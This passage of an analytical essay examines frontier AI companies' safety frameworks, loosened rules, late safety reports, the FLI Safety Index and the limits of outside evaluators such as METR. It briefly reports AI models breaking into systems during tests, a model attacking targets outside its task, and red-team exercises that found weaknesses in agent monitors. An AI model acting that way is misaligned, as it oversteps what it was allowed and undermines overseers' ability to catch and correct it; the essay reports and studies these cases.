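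The remaining cases are less clear. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon also compares its models with existing tools but doesn't say whether these include other AI models. The two studies disagree about Google. Stelling and colleagues write that version 2.0 had no provision for comparing risk with competitors', whereas Williams and colleagues trace the idea to that version, in which Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That sentence makes Google's precautions depend on its rivals, but it doesn't go as far as version 3.0, which, according to SaferAI, allows comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

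The basic argument for these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one model, blocking the same help in another may achieve little. But before a company can rely on this argument, it has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add much risk.

Companies often can't establish the first of these even about their own models. Anthropic, for example, could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Companies know less about a rival's model, and some of the rival's safeguards may be secret. A company that wants to release its own model sooner also has a reason to overestimate a rival's abilities and underestimate its precautions.

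A company can lower its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse only if attackers know about a rival's unprotected model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Suppose 60 of 100 would-be attackers know about the rival's model and can use it. Removing the safeguards from a second, better-known model could then help the other 40. It could also help the first 60 if the two models are good at different parts of the job.

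The argument fails more clearly for models that might escape human control. If each of two such models has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and a rival's recklessness does not reduce the danger from a company's own model. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that harm users' mental health, since more users means more people harmed. That example is less relevant because OpenAI's clause covers only the severe dangers that its framework tracks.

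They also worry about what happens when several companies have such clauses. If one company dropped its safeguards, others could quickly follow. Companies could also each make small concessions that look harmless alone but add up. For example, ten decisions that each increased the total risk by 5% would together increase it by 63%.

OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival would prevent part of this. If every company followed it, none could go below the least careful company in the market, but all could move close to that company's level. The AI clauses let the weakest competitor set the standard, whereas European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

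The industry is divided on this. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has warned that such comparisons could lead to "risk creep", but it has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A regulator could solve that problem by applying one threshold to everyone, but a company acting alone has to either accept the disadvantage or lower its standards.

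### Learning or loosening

Companies defend revisions to their safety frameworks by saying that a policy written in 2023 could not anticipate what they would know in 2026. This is true of some details. For example, a company that discovers that a test measures the wrong thing should replace it.

But a company that learns more about a danger should sometimes find that its rules were too lax and tighten them, and it should be able to explain what it learned. If a company relaxes a rule just before one of its models would break it, the rule has never restrained the company.

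| Revision | Reason given | Was the old rule about to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from October 2024: no longer promises to define ASL-4, with warning tests, before reaching ASL-3 | The levels now describe safeguards | Yes, within about seven months |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Its own safeguards would then prevent less harm | Possibly; it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology three months later, with safeguards |
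| xAI, August 2025: removes the draft's capability thresholds | No clear one | Yes; Grok 4 had already passed the cyber thresholds |
| Google, September 2025: removes the example of a doubling in research speed | No clear one | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026: removes the pledge to pause | Fixed requirements for future models were too rigid | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026: rewords the threshold for novel weapons | The literal wording did not match the intended danger | Yes; on a literal reading, many models already met it |
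| Anthropic, 2026: rewords the threshold for AI research twice | The threshold was hard to apply | Yes, but it announced in November that it had met the new one |

xAI's revision fits the charge of loosening best, because the thresholds disappeared after a model had passed them and the company gave no clear reason. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a more difficult case. The reason for rewording it may be a good one, since a threshold that many harmless models pass is badly written. But the company found the mistake only when the rule was about to require something of it, and it alone decided that the rule was at fault and the models were not.

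Anthropic's announcement that it had met the reworded research threshold, however, counts in its favour. So does its decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, since it could have avoided the expense by insisting that nobody had proved the danger.

These cases don't show whether the frameworks have become weaker or stronger overall, because critics pay more attention to promises that companies have weakened than to those they have strengthened. Google added categories of risk, and Anthropic gave its Trust the power to demand outside reviews. But some of the additions require little of the company. Google, for instance, called its first thresholds for misalignment "exploratory" and set no level of acceptable risk for them.

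Comparing companies by counts of known retreats would also be unfair to Anthropic, because it publishes a record of its changes, which makes its retreats easier to find than those of a company that does not explain its changes.

### Late frameworks and late reports

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. xAI had only a draft and finished it six months later.

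When Stelling and colleagues checked, at least six of the twenty signatories had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to a Chinese state research academy, seventeen Chinese companies had separately signed commitments to develop frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues could not find any published results.

A promise to publish a framework by a certain date is about the easiest kind to check, because checking it doesn't require access to a model or interpretation of a test. If nearly a third of the companies missed even this one, outsiders have little reason to assume that companies have been better at keeping promises outsiders can't check. But most of the companies with the most capable models did publish, so the failures are weaker evidence about the developers that pose the greatest immediate risk.

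Some of those developers have been late with the reports that are supposed to accompany their models. In spring 2025, according to Obsolete, Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and its first attempt contained little detail. A report published weeks after release can still help researchers, but outsiders can't use it to object before the public has the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but its model card is dated 20 August.

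The article also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. This is harder to interpret, because companies can automate some tests, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. But a few days leave little time for elicitation or experiments with human participants, such as the two-day planning trial that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.

Anthropic may also have missed a governance deadline. According to TIME, its Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months later, Anthropic's website listed only four directors and didn't show how many the Trust had chosen. The company had not answered Obsolete's question about this when the article appeared. A delay would matter because Anthropic had cited the Trust's role, along with the board's, as evidence that it could not rewrite its policy whenever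 it liked.

### Grading the companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance and information sharing. The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026 and includes model cards, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey, though four companies did not respond.

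| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Seven specialists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and graded each company in each area. They used absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

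The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. It recommended that Anthropic restore its pledge.

The index has some of the same weaknesses as the companies' ratings. The boundary between two grades is a matter of judgement, and a small disagreement can move a company across it. Anthropic scored 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and would probably have reached 2.7 if one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher in every area. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, so the fall is weak evidence that its conduct got worse.

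The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but readers can't see whether the seven reviewers agreed. An average of C could mean that everyone thought a company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others terrible. The institute does publish the evidence the panel used, so another panel could repeat the grading, though it might well reach different grades if it used different weights.

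The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and this affects what it measures. Its indicators include how companies engage with safety legislation, whether they answered the institute's survey and whether they endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, though the effect on its overall grade is probably small. Endorsing the statement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area, so it would make up about one-sixtieth of the total if all indicators and areas counted equally. The institute didn't assign the grades itself, but it chose the indicators and gathered the evidence.

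SaferAI and the institute agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, but they disagree about Google and Meta. Meta scores one point more than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, which counts only what the frameworks contain, while Google is well ahead of Meta in the institute's index. Their agreement about the leaders is weaker evidence because the index assesses safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI uses. Neither organization can show that a company with a better score is less likely to cause a disaster.

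Stelling and colleagues write that adopting rivals' best practices could make companies substantially safer if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, but they don't claim to have shown that association. It would be difficult to show, because the disasters the frameworks are meant to prevent are rare and companies disclose little about the ones they narrowly avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

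## What outside evaluators can check

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade companies mainly on what the companies publish. A few other organisations test models before release, read unpublished evidence or even work in a company's offices. The complaint that no independent body evaluates the models is therefore partly out of date, though how outdated it is depends on what these organisations are checking.

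### Four different checks

An outsider can test a model, review the company's report on it, audit the company's practices, or approve the model's risk tier. People often call each of these "independent evaluation", although a body that does one may have no role in the others.

Testing is the oldest kind of outside check. In November 2024 the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level, and jailbreaks got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before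 and after release. Nonprofits test models too. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested Astra.

Reviews of companies' own reports came later, and Anthropic is the main company to have commissioned them. METR published its first such review in October 2025. Audits have just begun. No outside body approves the tiers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

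| Check | What it can establish | Who does it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What the model can do and how it behaves | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR, SecureBio and others | Varies; some evaluators publish in full, while system cards may give only a summary |
| Reviewing a report | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | METR and SecureBio, at Anthropic | Varies; Anthropic has sometimes held a veto |
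| Auditing practices | Whether the company does what it claims and its safeguards work | METR, at Anthropic and more narrowly at OpenAI; Accenture has an agreement with Anthropic | METR, at Anthropic, subject to redactions |
| Approving the tier | Whether the rating is right and the company may go ahead | Nobody outside the company | Not applicable |

Outsiders have tested the models since at least 2024, so the critics are wrong if they mean that this never happens. But they are right that a company can assign a rating without any outsider's agreement. An evaluator may find that a model is better at hacking than its maker thought, but the company still decides how the finding affects the model's tier.

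Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though the companies give it free use of their products. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture, a consulting firm, does other business with Anthropic.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview confirmed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, and it limited access to selected partners because of the danger. In comments reprinted by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that withholding the model let Anthropic present itself as responsible while making its claims harder for independent experts to check. But another specialist quoted alongside her thought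 the claims looked substantial.

A false positive is a report of a security flaw that doesn't exist. The false positive rate matters because flaws are rare. If a program has 10,000 sections of code and ten are flawed, a tool that finds nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound sections will produce nine real reports and about 100 false ones. An announcement that described only the nine would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the tool raised any false alarms. False alarms make a big difference to a defender, because someone has to check every report.

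Her request for a comparison is just as reasonable. Programmers already use automated tools to find flaws, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. If those tools could have found most of the same flaws for the same money, Mythos Preview would have increased the danger much less than the announcement suggested.

The UK AI Security Institute did get access, and it tested a different part of the claim. Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, had averaged 16 steps. A later version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, the figure Anterola and colleagues used.

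This is good evidence that the model could plan and carry out a long attack by itself, and that it was well ahead of Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence of how good the model was, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from three to six could also be luck, since two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

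Completion rates can also make a modest improvement look dramatic. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete the attack three times in ten, and at 98.4% to complete it six times in ten. Steps in real attacks vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the calculation shows why a doubled score may not mean doubled skill. The word "exceptional" also needs care, because GPT-5.5's two successes in ten are statistically indistinguishable from three.

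The institute's result answers neither of Khlaaf's objections. A model can be good at getting through a practice network and still raise many false alarms when it searches real software for unknown flaws. The test also compared Mythos Preview with other AI models, not with the conventional security tools she had asked about.

Outside evaluators can also use smaller models to check whether the reported discoveries needed a model like Mythos Preview, but the result depends heavily on how the experiment is set up. If a researcher shows a small, cheap model the faulty section of code and it recognises the flaw, the flaw was evidently not hard to recognise. But Mythos Preview's contribution may have been to find that section among thousands of others, which the small model did not have to do. A fair test would give both models the whole program, with the same tools and budget, and count false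 alarms as well as discoveries.

Independent researchers had to wait to try anything similar on Mythos itself. In a reply to critics that thezvi reproduces, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards would have hindered researchers trying to measure how well the model hacks. Khlaaf's point about access therefore still partly held after the release, although the UK institute's involvement means some outside checking was always possible.

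In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task in pre-release simulations with some safeguards off.

### Four working days

Evaluators who get access often have very little time. According to SecureBio's disclosure about its work on Astra, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes, OpenAI agreed to five business days for the evaluation. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, the voluntary standard of minimum conditions for evaluations that the disclosure follows. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

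Limited testing time weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If SecureBio had seen a model do something dangerous on the second day, the finding would have been as sound as one from a month's work. If it saw nothing alarming in four days, the model might still have had abilities that better elicitation would have brought out. Companies rely on outside evaluators mostly for reassuring results, which rushed tests support least.

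Outside testers facing a release deadline also have to rely on much the same computer-based proxies as the companies, so when the two agree about biological risk, they may both be making the same mistake.

Even a long test before release can come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that such testing does not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a check timed to a launch would not have prevented it.

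### When METR reads the company's argument

METR can also check whether the evidence supports a company's conclusions. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the material it had varied a good deal from one review to the next.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment argument was much more limited. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal report and call their work "relatively lightweight". The November review of automated research was the most thorough because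 it was part of METR's 11-week investigation of the company's data.

In several of the reviews, METR accepts Anthropic's conclusion but has doubts about how the company reached it. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence for Opus 4.6 mostly clear but said that more analysis would have improved parts of the report. METR's May review of the case on automated research was more critical of the reasoning but also accepted the conclusion. thezvi summarised METR's October verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about the early warning threshold.

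A company could fairly quote these reviews as agreement that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not as approval of its risk assessments. Even if an assessor's doubtful method happens to give the right answer for one model, there is less reason to trust it on the next, which will be more capable.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on points that mattered to the company, so these reviews were not rubber stamps. But the contracts gave Anthropic a lot of control. It could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed some wording and a point of method but none of their conclusions. The veto still matters, because readers would probably never hear of a review that a company had blocked. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could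 tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

METR used a different arrangement for a study of several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any company could have pulled out partway through. METR showed participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. They could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note, so the lack of a redaction notice in the report doesn't show that nothing was redacted.

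The larger weakness of reviewing a document is that the company wrote it. Anthropic's August report moderately reassured thezvi, on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Jurkovic and colleagues had seen the internal version but could not confirm that it was complete.

One episode shows how much this can matter even when the company is trying to be open. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its July search, which had found three break-ins by Claude, had missed a set of test records. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, according to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine,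 and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, and it did so because it had to prepare for an outside review. Financial auditors would probably recognise this effect. But the wider search that followed relied on Claude to judge whether Claude had misbehaved. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. A model may catch errors that people miss, but its review of its own behaviour is not an outside check.

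The incidents also show that bringing in outsiders carries a risk. The same partner company had built all four of the misconfigured tests.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, under which six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

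The six evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share these details when there is a strong enough reason. METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

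Anthropic cannot veto what METR's team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This last right may be the most useful. It gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a complaint from METR could be more embarrassing than the redacted passage.

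Anthropic agreed to this access after negotiations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report from earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had asked AI developers to allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish without long delays, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

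Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and so far only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the most harmful risks that Anthropic tracks. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic has legitimate reasons to be careful about publishing details of how weapons might work, but a right to redact those details would be enough, without a veto over publication.

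Neither of METR's autumn reviews came out of the new arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed their terms before it existed, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described the work behind the November findings as separate. The heavy redactions in November are therefore not evidence of how the new rules will work, but they do point to a problem the rules leave unsolved. Even if METR can publish every conclusion, readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, but readers still can't check the conclusions themselves.

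Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argues that the comparison weakens the company's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he says, get teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

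Krell is right about the scale. If six people each read one record a minute for a 2,000-hour working year, they would read about 720,000 records, or 0.15% of those in Anthropic's widened search. The task isn't hopeless, because auditors in any industry work from samples. But the team will need software to choose what to read, and if it uses Anthropic's, it may miss incidents because of blind spots like the one that hid the fourth.

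The difference in authority seems more important than the difference in numbers. A bank does not choose its examiner, and the examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably choose someone else later. If the six evaluators concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the public, but Anthropic could still release it.

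METR has also done something close to auditing on a smaller scale. In March one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. This is a harder test of OpenAI's monitoring than replaying the July incident, because the attackers were free to try things that the designers had not thought of. The weaknesses found in both exercises are also a reason to doubt any estimate of residual risk that relies on such monitors catching nearly everything. Unlike a full audit, these exercises had no stated standard that the company could pass or fail.

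### The limits that evaluators admit

Evaluators are cautious about what their results mean. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a result means much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complicated. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent uses tools over many steps and may work with other agents, and each addition adds another source of variation in the results.

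Models that recognise tests are harder to evaluate. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has written that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Outside evaluators may design tests that are less familiar to the model, but they usually know less about how the company trained it, so they are not obviously better placed than the company to deal with this problem.

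None of them concludes that testing is worthless. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing it to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he can't say whether they are sufficient at any given time. Both positions are consistent with using outside tests to catch a company's mistakes without treating a clean result as proof of safety.

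The evaluators' second worry is that the companies "have all the bargaining power", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, puts it. No law requires companies to submit to outside evaluations, so an evaluator who finds the terms insulting can only decline, and the company can then invite another who will accept them. Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and to specify how thorough they must be. Stosz describes transparency as "quite poor overall right now", partly because system cards often report a result without explaining the method behind it.

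The plainest conflicts of interest are financial. Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic, but another part of the firm already works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' announcements did not mention this. Accounting firms have long faced the same conflict, since a firm that hopes to keep selling advice to a client has a reason to audit that client leniently. Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous, but the companies could at least have disclosed the relationship and explained how they would keep the evaluation separate from the promotional work.

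METR has a different difficulty, because AI companies don't pay it but do control its access to unreleased models. It says that its work with those models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". With $71 million in new commitments from donors, its finances could easily withstand offending Anthropic, but that money can't buy access to a model Anthropic hasn't released. Companies also have some reason to be careful about granting access, since METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

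METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with employees of such companies. The harshest criticism comes from *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. It describes a self-reinforcing network in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, and the alarm strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. It adds that investors in the companies also support the institutions that assess them.

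Much of that article is beside the point. For example, it objects to the METR chief executive's views on immigration, which don't affect whether METR can interpret benchmark results. It also suggests that evaluators have an interest in exaggerating danger, whereas critics such as Khlaaf worry more that closeness to the companies will make them lenient. METR's record doesn't fit either suspicion well, since it has repeatedly found the risk to be low while criticising the company's reasons for thinking so. But the concern about shared funding and friendships doesn't depend on the politics. People who move in the same circle may sincerely agree because they share assumptions, which disclosure forms won't reveal.

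Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, gave NPR the usual reply that evaluators need expertise, which will probably mean their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess. By one estimate, the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Even two of the critics, Khlaaf and Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

He is probably right that complete separation would leave nobody competent to do the work, but evaluators don't all have to come from the same place. Bloomfield's background includes nuclear safety, where people have spent decades learning to scrutinize a company's argument that its plant is safe. Reuel points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Few of them get the kind of access that METR has, and the companies currently decide whether to grant it.

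## Whether safety claims work as marketing

Outside evaluators see only what the companies agree to show them, so the public often has to decide how far to trust a company's own safety claims. Many critics trust these claims very little because they regard them as marketing. They usually mean one of three things by this, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
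|---|---|---|
| Warnings of danger advertise a product's power | Outsiders find the warnings exaggerated, and buyers or investors respond to them | Outsiders confirm the warnings, or the warnings drive buyers away |
| A reputation for safety wins customers and investors | Customers choose a supplier because of it, or investors pay more for the shares | Customers leave because the safeguards are too strict |
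| Self-regulation keeps regulators away | Governments drop or soften laws because companies already have frameworks | Companies lobby for binding rules that would cost them money |

Proof that safety claims pay would not be proof that they are false.

### Warnings that make a product sound powerful

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model much simpler than ChatGPT, but held back the full version because it feared malicious uses. It released the model months later anyway. Dnes.bg's *Те го създадоха. Страхуват се от него*, a Bulgarian version of a BBC article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since conceded that the fears were unfounded. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was then an OpenAI executive and led the research team that built GPT-2.

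The GPT-2 case shows that a company can get a lot of attention for a mistaken warning, but it doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated on purpose. Nobody had much experience with such models, and OpenAI was not yet selling access to them, though publicity could still help it attract staff and investors.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if abilities like the model's reached people who would misuse them. It gave the model to more than 40 selected organisations so that they could fix security flaws before hackers found them. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement despite this precaution.

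Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, though he had given similar warnings about AI himself. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also had an obvious reason to play down Anthropic's announcement, since he runs its main competitor, OpenAI.

Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* collects other reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of language models, called the risk "overblown" and added, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the announcement as "BS from self-delusion". David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a history of "scare tactics".

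Shannon Vallor, who teaches the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, told the BBC that if companies describe their technology as almost supernaturally dangerous, people feel powerless and come to think that only the companies can protect them. She also thinks talk of an apocalypse makes other harms, such as wrong medical diagnoses, look minor.

These critics agree less than they seem to. Marcus suspects that Anthropic manipulated its audience, while LeCun's word "self-delusion" implies that Anthropic believed what it was saying. Sacks accepts that losing control of AI is a legitimate worry, but in May 2025 he complained that companies were hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Most of these people held their views long before Mythos and would probably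 have reacted in much the same way to any similar announcement, so their reactions are weak evidence about Mythos itself. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are better evidence, and they confirmed part of Anthropic's claim.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the BBC that the company had been clear about these matters and sent blog posts by other organisations that supported its claims about Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic did not respond to the suggestion that it had limited access because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

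That suggestion matters because Amodei presents the decision as a sacrifice. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding such models back from February to June. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers, it gave up much less, but only Anthropic knows how much spare capacity it had.

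Critics also point to timing. Tech Trenches lists warnings from Anthropic that came close to a product launch or a step towards its share sale. For example, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, ten days before the company released Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic has launches and financial milestones so often that many of its statements are bound to fall near one. If these events came exactly once every 30 days, a warning issued on a random day would have a 70% chance of falling within ten days of one. Tech Trenches accepts that it can't prove anyone timed the warnings.

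There is better evidence that people at Anthropic really are afraid. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, although he thought the risk from current models was low. These statements are unlikely to have been planned as advertising. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that the employees are sincere but thinks Anthropic benefits anyway, because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

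Sincere fear doesn't make the ratings accurate, however. Coxon believes in the danger and still thinks the company's precautions are inadequate.

There is good evidence that warnings attract attention, but little that they help sell anything. Critics would need to show that customers or investors bought because a warning impressed them, and so far they have mostly pointed to coincidences of timing.

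### Whether a reputation for safety sells

Anthropic uses its safety work to protect its reputation. When Coxon resigned, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It responded to him by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and citing its dangerous-capability tests and its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM describes that policy as setting out when to slow development, but seven months earlier Anthropic had removed the policy's main pledge to pause. A reader who knew only the policy's name could easily have been more reassured than its text justified.

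The effect on sales is less clear, because the same safeguard can attract some buyers and annoy others. Amodei has said that responsible practices help with recruitment and sometimes with customers. But in his October defence of the company, he said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and that biologists joke about them.

Other explanations for Anthropic's commercial success don't involve safety. Investment analysts at PitchBook, in *Anthropic* (2026), credit Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which customers have built so deeply into their systems that switching would be difficult. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic told investors people try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to adopt it. A business may also value a supplier that protects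 its data and makes few mistakes, but that kind of safety has little to do with a model's risk rating for biological weapons.

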